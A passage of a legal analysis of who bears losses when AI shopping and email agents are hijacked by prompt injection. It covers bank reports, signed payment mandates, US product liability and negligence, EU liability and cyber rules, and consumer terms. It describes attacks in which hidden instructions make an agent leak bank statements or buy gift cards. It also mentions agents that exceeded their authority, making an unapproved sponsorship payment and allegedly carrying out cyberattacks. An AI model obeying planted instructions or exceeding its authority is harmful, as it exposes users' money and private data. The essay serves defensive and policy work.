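On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB raised these problems in a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. According to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, the banks want to enable shopping by agents and find their customers enthusiastic, but think the technology is moving faster than consumer protection. They wrote that customers worry about losing money to fraud and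 "are not sure whether they will be protected".

The banks objected to agents that ask for customers' card details and type them straight into websites, or that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction. *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site, adds that the banks expect more payment disputes and think consumers are left exposed when it is unclear who is responsible for an agent that exceeded its authority. The report came out around the same time as news of a serious flaw in Meta's Muse.

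The banks also want each transaction to carry a record of what the customer asked for, what authority she gave, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record would help an honest customer who had set a $100 limit, and it would also help a bank refuse a customer who had approved the $900. Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026) notes that payment companies were already pressing ahead with the technology.

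### Signed records of what the user approved

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a shared format for proving what a user approved, in September 2025. Its main component is the mandate, a digitally signed record. The user's device produces the signature from the mandate's text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone later changes "$100" to "$900" in the text.

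If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she wants the agent to shop without her, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as the type of goods and a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the card company that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. In the example, she would sign an intent mandate for groceries up to $100. The gift card order would not match it, and a shop, card network or card company that compared the two could refuse the payment.

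The card networks are building similar controls. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a protocol that lets shops verify an agent, payment tokens tied to one authorised agent, and identifiers that let banks see when an agent started a purchase. Santander used Mastercard's Agent Pay system for what the two companies describe as the first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated bank's framework, according to Trusted Agents' newsletter *The Agentic Shift*. The agent worked within preset limits. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that both networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

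A signed $100 limit could improve the user's legal position as well as block the payment. A shop that has seen the limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $900, so the argument from apparent authority largely fails. If the card company also receives the mandate, the user can argue that she told it in advance what the agent was not allowed to do, unlike the mother in the debit card example, who had told only her daughter. Under section 10 of UETA, a buyer can cancel an erroneous order if she and the shop had agreed on a security procedure for catching errors, she followed it, and the shop didn't but would have caught the error if it had. Checking mandates might well count as such a procedure.

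But a signature proves only that someone with access to her key approved a particular text, not that she read it or understood the risk. A hijacked agent could prepare a mandate for $900 of gift cards and present it among a dozen routine requests. If she signs it, the record becomes the bank's best evidence against her. The device should therefore display the amount and the payee on a screen the agent can't alter.

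A mandate also doesn't stop an attack that stays within its terms. A hidden instruction could make the agent buy $95 of overpriced olive oil from the attacker's shop, and every signature would be valid. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, points out that most of these protocols verify the buyer but do far less to verify the seller. It cites a scam-detection service that found websites impersonating British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations.

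A record also doesn't determine who pays if nobody checks it. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that private network rules, which already bind banks and merchants, could extend to AI developers. American card networks have used such rules before to speed up the adoption of a safety measure. From 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card, the loss generally fell on the shop or the card company, whichever had not adopted chip technology. A similar rule for agents could charge the $900 to the company that received the user's signed $100 limit and still let the payment through.

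## When the law requires a fix and not only a warning

A bank may refund the $900, but it won't restore deleted photographs or compensate anyone for a leaked letter. The injured person has to sue for those losses, and usually sues the provider. Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes. A defect is a failure of design, manufacture or warning that makes a product less safe than the law requires. A provider that warned the user clearly can therefore still lose because it should have built the agent differently.

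### Design defects and warning defects

State courts make most American product liability law, and many follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 2, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design makes the product "not reasonably safe". The test for a warning defect is the same, with a reasonable instruction or warning in place of the alternative design.

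An agent could have both kinds of defect. It may have a warning defect if the provider mentions hidden instructions only on a help page, and a design defect if it will email bank statements to any address without a check.

Under comment l to section 2, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is no substitute. The comment's reasons are that warnings may not reach people, and that people may be inattentive or have little motivation to obey them. In its example, a worker slips while jumping onto the back of a moving garbage truck, and the compactor severs his foot. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He may still argue that it needed a guard, since he couldn't obey the warning while falling. Similarly, the woman with the overnight email couldn't be careful with a message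 she never opened.

The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and it exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this mismatch, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The mechanic still won compensation because the jury could find that a stronger edge, which rival tyres already had, would have prevented the explosion.

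Other courts are less strict. Under the previous Restatement, from 1965, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and some courts still give weight to that assumption. California also lets a claimant win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. A prominent warning might help the provider under that test, since it lowers expectations.

### What a safer agent would give up

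A claimant normally has to name the alternative design. Several exist for agents, and each costs the user something.

| Safer design | Would it have protected the bank statements? | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| No access to payments | No, though it would have stopped the gift card purchase | Shopping and paying bills |
| Sending only to approved addresses | Yes | Automatic replies to anyone new |
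| Separating reading from acting | Yes, if no email can add a step or a recipient | Open-ended tasks that depend on what the emails contain |
| Confirmation before private files go to someone new | Only if she read the address | A little time and attention |

The most ambitious of these separates reading from acting. The Frontier Model Forum describes one version, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program. A separate piece of software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about where it may go. If the user asks it to send last month's bank statement to Anna, text in a stranger's email can't add a second recipient, because the email isn't part of the program. When CaMeL's designers tested it in 2025 on a standard set of agent tasks, it completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

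A claimant's lawyer would emphasize that small gap. But the woman had asked her agent to answer whatever needed a reply, and nobody can write a program for that without first reading the mail. The loss of usefulness therefore mainly affects broad requests, which are the ones providers advertise.

Asking the user to confirm an action is cheaper, but it resembles a warning and can fail for the same reasons. Frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, so a claimant who proposes confirmation as her safer design should ask for a single prompt that appears rarely, not one before every step.

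### The defence that no complete fix exists

The provider will answer that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, and that every competitor's agent has the same weakness. Comment l gives this defence some support, because an adequate warning is normally enough where no safer design is reasonably possible.

But section 2 requires only a design that would have reduced the risk. A new car without seat belts would be defective even though seat belts don't save everyone. The defence covers only the risk that remains after the provider has taken reasonable precautions, so it doesn't excuse omitting them or leaving a repairable flaw like the one in Claude Cowork unfixed.

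Critics can also reply that the provider chose to ship the agent, and could have waited if it wasn't safe enough to read mail from strangers. American courts will probably resist the broadest form of this argument, because they seldom condemn a whole category of useful product. The Restatement lists alcohol, firearms and above-ground swimming pools among the products whose sale courts generally leave to legislatures. It allows a possible exception for products that are very dangerous and have very little use, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets at children. An agent that lets a disabled man do his own banking is too useful to fit that exception. The argument is stronger against particular choices, such as letting an agent send files to new addresses from the first day.

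Some providers make the safer design optional, as OpenAI does with Lockdown Mode. New York's highest court considered optional safety equipment in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A bus company had declined to buy reversing alarms, partly because of the noise, and a reversing bus later hit one of its drivers. The court ruled for the manufacturer because the buyer knew buses thoroughly, knew the alarm was available, and was in the best position to judge whether it needed one.

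Informed consent matters here even though the claim is about design. A security researcher who leaves Lockdown Mode off is much like the bus company, but someone who has never heard of the setting is not. A provider that wants to leave a safety decision to its customers therefore has to make sure they understand it.

### Obstacles for an American claimant

A plaintiff may have to prove that the agent is a product. The Restatement covers tangible goods and other things that people buy and use in a similar way, but not services. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend was not a product under New Jersey law. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where a mother sued over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design and not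 the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle. A complaint that an agent emailed away someone's files is about what the software did, so it should fit the Florida approach fairly well.

The economic loss rule is a more serious obstacle. Product liability covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. The $900 is a purely financial loss, and copying a bank statement damages nothing she owns. She would have a stronger claim for deleted photographs, if the court accepts that files are property.

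Some states have relaxed the rule against negligence claims for purely financial losses when the case involves stolen data, while others apply it more strictly. Hackers stole the personal and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, and used some of them to file false tax returns. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the state's supreme court let the employees sue for their financial losses because UPMC's duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract.

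She also has to prove causation, meaning that the safer design would have prevented this harm. The planted message may have included an instruction to delete it. The provider may have replaced the model since, and even the same model can respond differently to the same text. The provider's logs are the best evidence, and an American court can order the provider to hand them over, but the lawyers and experts would cost far more than $900.

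Finally, the provider will blame the attacker. Courts do sometimes hold that a crime breaks the link between a product and the harm. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, a federal appeals court refused to hold fertiliser manufacturers liable for the bomb. But the bombers had turned the fertiliser into something else, whereas someone who plants a prompt injection uses the agent as the provider sold it. The provider has also predicted such attacks in writing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens.

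### Negligence and the autonomy defence

A negligence claim is about the provider's conduct, so it can succeed even if the agent is a service. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI, explains that California law makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on herself.

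A well-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

Suppose ten million people use an agent, and a successful attack costs its victim $500 on average. A new confirmation step would stop half of the successful attacks but take each user an hour a year. If users' time is worth $10 an hour, the burden is $100 million a year.

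If each user faces one attack a year and 0.08% succeed, there are 8,000 hijackings. The step saves $2 million, so leaving it out isn't careless. If each user faces one attack a month and 1.4% succeed, there are 1.68 million hijackings and the step saves $420 million, so leaving it out is plainly careless. All of these numbers are invented except the two success rates. A provider that has never measured how often attackers try will find it hard to argue that it weighed the risk.

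California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging, according to Blycha and colleagues, that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The suit followed alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's own models and agents, so it may have little bearing on agents that outsiders hijack.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The committee knew of no defendant that had won with this defence. Air Canada had tried a similar one, claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay the misinformed passenger $812.02.

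The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban on the defense that an AI acted autonomously "narrow but targeted". Business groups had worried that the ban would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly preserves all three. AB 316 therefore does little for the victim of a prompt injection, because the provider will instead argue that a criminal made the agent act.

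The word "used" means the law also applies to the user. If the user's sister sues her over the leaked biopsy letter, she can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but she can still argue that she took reasonable care and that the provider was at fault.

### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes several of the American obstacles. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and an AI provider as a manufacturer. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. This exemption may protect the developers of OpenClaw, but it does not protect a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product.

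Member states must adopt the directive's rules by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December, a cutoff that a correction moved by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted them. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Until a country adopts the rules, its residents generally can't use the directive directly against a private company.

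OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers and European Pro users on 2 December, a week before the new rules start. The 1985 directive still governs products already on the market, and lawyers never settled whether it covers software. But a substantial modification counts as a new product, even if it arrives as an update. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also change or increase the danger. An update that let dots move money between bank accounts might qualify.

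Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account, and a vulnerability can itself make a product defective. According to the directive's preamble, as in comment l, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't escape liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". The preamble also counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse caused by a machine operator's loss of concentration, and a user who clicks through her twentieth confirmation of the day is in a similar position.

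The directive is much less generous about which losses count. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. If a hijacked agent deletes family photographs, the user can claim the cost of restoring them, unless she has a backup. She can't claim for files she also uses for work. Leaked data and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves, so she couldn't claim for the stolen bank statements or the gift cards. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this gap with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login will bear any losses.

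Someone whose private letter leaks could claim if the leak caused medically recognised psychological harm. Otherwise she would have to rely on the GDPR, which provides compensation for breaches of data protection law, including for distress. Neither law requires claimants to be customers, so the sister could sue too.

The directive's state-of-the-art defence won't help manufacturers much in liability claims over prompt injection. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but providers have published this one themselves. Whether anyone could have fixed it matters only at the earlier stage, when the court decides how much safety the public may expect. Reed Smith notes that Finland doesn't allow the defence at all.

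An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product, but the user's own carelessness can, such as failing to install an update. European Union law also lets a court order the provider to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, and requires the court to presume a defect if the provider refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

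In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed companion law that would have eased the burden of proof in ordinary fault-based claims against AI companies. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the European lawmaker Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is split over bringing such rules back. The UK still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive and leaves it unclear whether software is covered.

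### The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates security before anyone suffers harm. One of the essential requirements in its Annex I is that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This requirement applies from 11 December 2027, a date Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave in September. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

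The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use in practice. Prompt injection seems to fit both definitions. Read literally, the requirement would ban every current agent that reads text from strangers.

The Commission probably doesn't intend that. Annex I ties the requirement to a risk assessment, and the Commission accepted in its July 2026 guidance that no product can be free of all risk. But under that guidance, which isn't binding, manufacturers must judge the remaining risk by the act's requirements, not by their own tolerance or commercial plans. If they can't deal with a risk adequately, they may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose, according to Orrick. For an agent, this could mean removing abilities, as many of the safer designs do.

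A specific flaw with a known repair is easier to judge. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidance as not requiring manufacturers to fix every vulnerability immediately. If they find one just before a launch, they may consider a short delay. Anthropic had known of the Cowork flaw for more than ten weeks when it released the agent, so it would have struggled to defend that launch under these rules.

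Cloud agents fall partly outside the act. Orrick explains that a product must be something the user can run herself, such as a download, and that software she only uses remotely is usually out of scope. But if an app depends on its maker's servers for one of its functions, the act also covers the processing on those servers. The act would therefore probably cover an agent installed as a phone app, including its model in the cloud, but probably not the same agent used through a website. Forkast writes that AI agents fall "squarely" within the act, which is true of installed agents but too simple for agents used remotely.

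Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already in use. A manufacturer must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours. Its final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

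Forkast includes prompt injection among the reportable threats. That seems right once there is reliable evidence of a real attack, but a researcher's demonstration isn't enough. The rules suit ordinary bugs better, since one bug produces one report and then a patch. If every hijacked inbox counted separately, a large provider might have to file reports constantly. It would be more sensible for providers to report each new technique and what they have done to limit it.

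From December 2027 the two European laws will reinforce each other. If a claimant shows that an agent did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court must presume the agent was defective unless the provider proves otherwise.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should make the party that could have avoided a loss most cheaply pay for it. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and courts don't have to work out those precautions in advance.

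The provider is usually best placed to prevent prompt injection. It trains the model, chooses the default settings and sees attacks on millions of accounts, so one improvement protects every user. A user would have to study the subject to protect a single inbox. Under negligence law, a careful provider can release a risky agent and leave the remaining losses with its customers. If it had to pay for those losses regardless of fault, it would release the agent only if it expected the agent to earn more than the harm it caused.

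But some precautions are easier for the user to take than for the provider. She knows which folder holds her medical records, and she loses nothing by leaving it unlinked if the agent doesn't need it. If the provider had to compensate her for every loss, she would have less reason to take such precautions. This is a reason to reduce her compensation when she ignored a clear and easy precaution, but not when the provider hid the advice on a help page.

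Full liability would also raise the price of agents. A cautious customer with an inbox full of newsletters would help pay for the risk created by someone who links a company's accounts. Providers might refuse riskier customers or remove features, and the man who can't use his hands would lose more than most. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability could deter people from using agents at all if the responsible companies can't practically manage or insure the risk.

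The argument also depends on victims claiming compensation. A customer notices a missing $900, but the sister may never learn that a stranger has her letter, and the provider pays nothing for a loss that nobody claims. Liability therefore gives providers the least incentive to prevent leaks, the harm that money repairs least well. A ban on releasing agents with known vulnerabilities doesn't depend on anyone suing, but a regulator still has to find out about the vulnerabilities.

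## Terms that put the risk on the user

A provider that might owe compensation under these laws can try to avoid paying it by contract. The woman with the overnight email accepted the terms of service when she opened her account, probably without reading them. Those terms may make her responsible for what the agent did with her bank statements and limit the compensation she can claim.

### What the clauses contain

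On a help page, Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" that Claude performs on their behalf, including any changes to data. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), its contract with US consumers, similarly makes users responsible for "all Actions", defined as things Claude does on their behalf "based on your Inputs".

That definition may not cover what a hijacked agent does. The agent sent the email with the bank statements on a stranger's instructions and for his benefit, so it arguably acted neither on the user's behalf nor based on her input. Anthropic could reply that the stranger's message became part of her input, because under its terms a user's input may include other people's content. Courts usually resolve a real ambiguity in a standard contract against the company that wrote it, which would help her.

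Anthropic offers US consumers its service "as is" and excludes damages of every kind, even foreseeable ones. If it is liable anyway, it will pay at most the last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude indirect losses, including lost data, and cap liability for other losses at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. If a hijacked agent spent $900 on gift cards and the bank refused a refund, a customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

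Anthropic also asks US consumers to indemnify it, which means covering its losses and legal costs from claims related to their use of the service. If the user's sister sued Anthropic over the leaked biopsy letter, Anthropic could try to recover those costs from the user. OpenAI asks only businesses to indemnify it.

OpenAI offers features with its "Elevated Risk" label "outside of the standard representations and warranties" for its generally available services, and tells people to turn them on only if they understand and are comfortable with the risks. American consumers lose little by this, since the standard terms give them no warranties. The exclusion matters more to business customers, who may have negotiated some. Treude (2026) notes in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* that OpenAI also excludes beta services from its promises to indemnify customers.

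Treude compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, no matter how much the agent did on its own. This is reasonable for a suggested line of code, which a developer can read before using, but much harder to defend for an agent that answers email while its user is asleep.

Europeans get better terms from the same companies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, promise reasonable skill and care. The British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) keeps users responsible for all actions but acknowledges that paying customers have a legal right to a service of satisfactory quality.

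| Consumer terms | Promise about quality | Cap on compensation | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US | None | 12 months' fees or $100 | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims courts remain available |
| Anthropic, US | None | Six months' fees or $100 | Courts in San Francisco |
| OpenAI, Europe | Reasonable skill and care | None for consumers | The user's local courts |
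| Anthropic, UK | Satisfactory quality, for paying customers | Six months' fees or £100, with exceptions | Courts in the UK |

In Europe, OpenAI also accepts responsibility for losses it causes that were reasonably foreseeable when the customer agreed to the terms. It has published descriptions of attacks that steal tax documents, so it could hardly call such a theft unforeseeable. It would probably rely instead on the terms' exclusion of events beyond its reasonable control, but that defence would be weak for a flaw OpenAI knew about and did not fix.

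### Four things a clause can do

A clause that makes users "responsible" could state who acted, disclaim a warranty, waive a claim, or record that the user accepted a known risk. Informed consent in the moral sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of these.

Who acted depends on the facts and on the law's rules for attributing acts. A user who asks her agent to book a hotel room has booked it once the agent does, even if she has never heard of prompt injection. But she hasn't resigned from her job if a stranger's email makes the agent send a resignation, even if she is a security researcher who knew this could happen. Her contract with the provider also can't decide who acted for the purposes of her employer or her bank, because neither signed it.

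*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that nobody attacked. A user asks it to help arrange meetings at Davos, and it agrees to a sponsorship payment of at least five figures. Under the paper's approach, the user is liable only if she controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent used, and a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise such a payment. A developer that let the agent negotiate without a spending limit or a confirmation step may be liable instead.

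A warranty is a promise about a product's quality, either made by the seller or implied by law. A disclaimer can remove a warranty even if the buyer never read the disclaimer. But some states don't allow certain disclaimers in consumer sales, so a buyer in those states keeps the warranty even if she understood the disclaimer.

In a waiver, a person gives up a legal claim in advance. A customer who clicks through OpenAI's terms may lose the right to join a class action without knowing what one is. But courts refuse to enforce some waivers, no matter how well the person understood them.

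A record that a user accepted a risk is only evidence of consent, because the user may have clicked hastily without really consenting. A well-informed user may also consent even if the provider keeps no record of it. Accepting a risk doesn't by itself waive a claim for the provider's carelessness.

### "As is" sales in the US

The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller can normally exclude this warranty with words such as "as is". A written disclaimer that names the warranty must be conspicuous.

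Anthropic says it uses capital letters in its terms "to make sure that you see it". Treude doubts that capitals help people understand, and a federal appeals court has ridiculed lawyers who think capitalizing text makes it conspicuous. Customers who open the terms will notice the capitals, but most customers never open them.

The Uniform Commercial Code may not apply to an agent in the cloud, because many courts treat such software as a service. That would hardly help the user, since the law implies fewer warranties for services. She may have a stronger claim based on what the provider promised. Under the Code, a seller can't make a specific promise about a product and then cancel it with a general disclaimer. If "You're always in control" is specific enough to count as a promise, an "as is" clause doesn't cancel it. Massachusetts also refuses to enforce disclaimers of implied warranties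 in consumer sales, including sales of services.

A company also has to show that the customer agreed to its terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software from a page that mentioned the licence further down, and a federal appeals court held that they weren't bound by the licence's arbitration clause. Anthropic's statement about browser actions probably doesn't bind anyone merely because it is on a help page. The similar clause in the terms is more likely to, because courts regularly enforce terms that a customer accepted with a click, even if the customer didn't read them.

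The customer can then argue that a term is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. California courts look for unfairness both in how the contract was made, such as a standard form offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and in the term itself. They require some of each, but if the term is very harsh, they require less unfairness in how the contract was made. A $100 cap on liability for the loss of someone's private files looks open to this challenge, though a provider would argue that it can't accept unlimited liability for a $20 subscription.

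OpenAI's arbitration clause would be harder to defeat because customers can opt out and hearings take place by video where possible. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court also held that federal law overrides a California rule against class action waivers in many consumer contracts. The woman who lost $900 could still go to a small claims court, but the cap would still apply.

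### Assumption of risk and Tunkl

Under the American doctrine of express assumption of risk, a person who agrees in advance to bear a risk can't sue over the resulting harm, even if the other party was negligent. An official comment to the Restatement (Second) of Torts comes close to requiring informed consent. If the defendant wrote the agreement and the other person merely accepted it, its terms must have been "brought home to him and understood by him". In practice, many courts accept a signature on a clearly worded release as enough.

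In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a girl who drowned at a city summer camp, California's Supreme Court held that even a clear release generally can't cover future gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care. Failing to stop a new kind of prompt injection wouldn't be gross negligence, but leaving a simple, known flaw unfixed might be.

Courts refuse to enforce some waivers even when the provider was only ordinarily negligent. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), Hugo Tunkl signed "Conditions of Admission" that released a charitable research hospital from liability for its employees' wrongful acts. He later sued over the alleged negligence of two doctors. A jury found that he knew, or should have known, what the release meant. The California Supreme Court still held the release invalid, because an agreement between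 a hospital and an entering patient affects the public interest.

The court listed six signs of such an agreement, though an agreement need not show all of them. The business is suitable for public regulation. Its service is important, and for some people a practical necessity. It offers that service to the general public. It has much greater bargaining power than its customers. It uses a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence. The customer's person or property is under its control and exposed to its carelessness.

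An email agent shows most of these signs. Providers sell agents to almost any adult on standard terms, control the software that handles the customer's files, and don't give consumers the option of paying more to keep the provider fully liable. Necessity is the weakest point, because most people can answer their own email, and California courts have upheld many releases for gyms and sports. But the test covers services that are necessary for only some members of the public, such as the man who can't use his hands. A court might also protect files less than a patient's body.

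Section 1668 of California's Civil Code, the statute behind *Tunkl*, also bars contracts that let people escape responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or "violation of law, whether willful or negligent" (quoted in At the Lectern, *Contractually limiting damages for willful injury is not allowed*, 2025). In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. Vanlaw Food Products, Inc*, Liu (2025) confirmed for a unanimous court that the section rules out caps on damages for wilful injury as well as complete releases. In a later case described by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, a cyclist who hit a pothole had signed a release covering the City of Oakland. The court held that no waiver could protect the city from a claim that it had breached a statutory duty meant for public safety.

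Releasing an agent with a known weakness isn't wilful injury, since the provider is trying to prevent the harm. But lying about a specific flaw could be fraud, and a $100 cap wouldn't limit that claim. These California rules matter outside the state because OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law for their US consumer contracts.

### Unfair terms in the EU

The European Union's 1993 *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)* covers terms that a company wrote in advance and the consumer couldn't negotiate. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stays in force.

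In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice said that courts should judge good faith by asking whether a company dealing fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that she would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. A user might well accept that no filter is perfect, but it's hard to imagine her agreeing to take responsibility for every message a stranger makes the agent send, with her own compensation capped at the price of a few months' subscription.

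Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six AI services as a European consumer would. They report that all six made users liable for the system's output but gave no guidance on how to control it and no assurance of its quality. They consider several of these terms potentially unfair, partly because the directive's list of suspect terms includes ones that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a service performs badly. OpenAI's European terms promise skill and care, which makes them more balanced than that summary suggests. Consumer groups can bring a single action against several companies that use similar terms, where national law allows it.

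Informed consent can make an unfair term binding, but not in advance. In *Ibercaja Banco* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed a consumer to give up her objection to an unfair term if her consent was free and informed, but not to waive her rights under the directive for future disputes. A waiver given when switching on an agent would cover future disputes.

### Separate acceptance under Article 8(5)

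The European Union's Digital Content Directive (2019), which covers digital products and services, lets a consumer accept a shortfall in advance. Under Article 8, a service must have the qualities, including security, that are normal for its type and that the consumer can reasonably expect. Article 8(5) makes an exception if the provider specifically informed the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short and the consumer "expressly and separately accepted that deviation" when making the contract.

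*Deviation from Objective Requirements for Conformity With a Contract of Digital Content* (Mantrov, Kārkliņš and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions for a consumer to accept a shortfall in digital content. An "as is" clause isn't enough because it doesn't identify any particular shortfall. A link isn't enough either, because the company must bring the information to the consumer directly. The consumer can accept by ticking a box, but the company can't tick it for her, and agreeing to the general terms doesn't count. The company generally has to prove that it met every condition. A consumer who already knew about the problem from a popular blog still hasn't accepted it, so here the law can require more than informed consent.

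The standard depends partly on what consumers can reasonably expect, taking account of the company's public statements. Someone whose provider promised that she would always be in control can reasonably expect that strangers won't give her agent orders. A provider might still argue that it doesn't need the exception because every agent is open to prompt injection, which makes the weakness normal, but a cautious provider would ask for her acceptance.

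For an email agent, the screen might read:

> This agent does not meet the standard you would normally expect of software that answers your email, which is to take orders only from you. Anyone who can email you may be able to control it, even through a message you never open. They could make it send your emails or linked files to a stranger, or write to people in your name. We block many attempts but cannot block them all, and we cannot get back what it has sent. ☐ I accept that other people's messages may control this agent. If you leave the box empty, the agent will not have access to your email, and you can keep the rest of your account. Ticking the box does not excuse us from taking reasonable care or affect your data protection rights.

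| Condition | This screen | A click on the general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a particular shortfall | Yes, control by outsiders | No, the terms disclaim quality in general |
| Explains that the service is below the normal standard | Yes, at the start | No |
| Puts the information in front of the user in time | Yes, if it appears before she agrees to use the agent | No, she would have to open a link and search |
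| Gets her express acceptance | Yes, she ticks an empty box | Not to this shortfall |
| Keeps that acceptance separate | Yes | No, one click covers everything |

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for customers of its Irish company bind people who use the service even if they haven't expressly agreed. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label comes closer to the standard of informed consent, but turning on a labelled feature shows only that the user wants it, not that they separately accept its weakness.

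Article 8(5) refers to the time when the contract is made, which could be a problem with existing customers. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT two years before dots existed couldn't have accepted the weaknesses of dots when she subscribed. The provider's safest course is to make a new agreement with her when she first switches on the agent.

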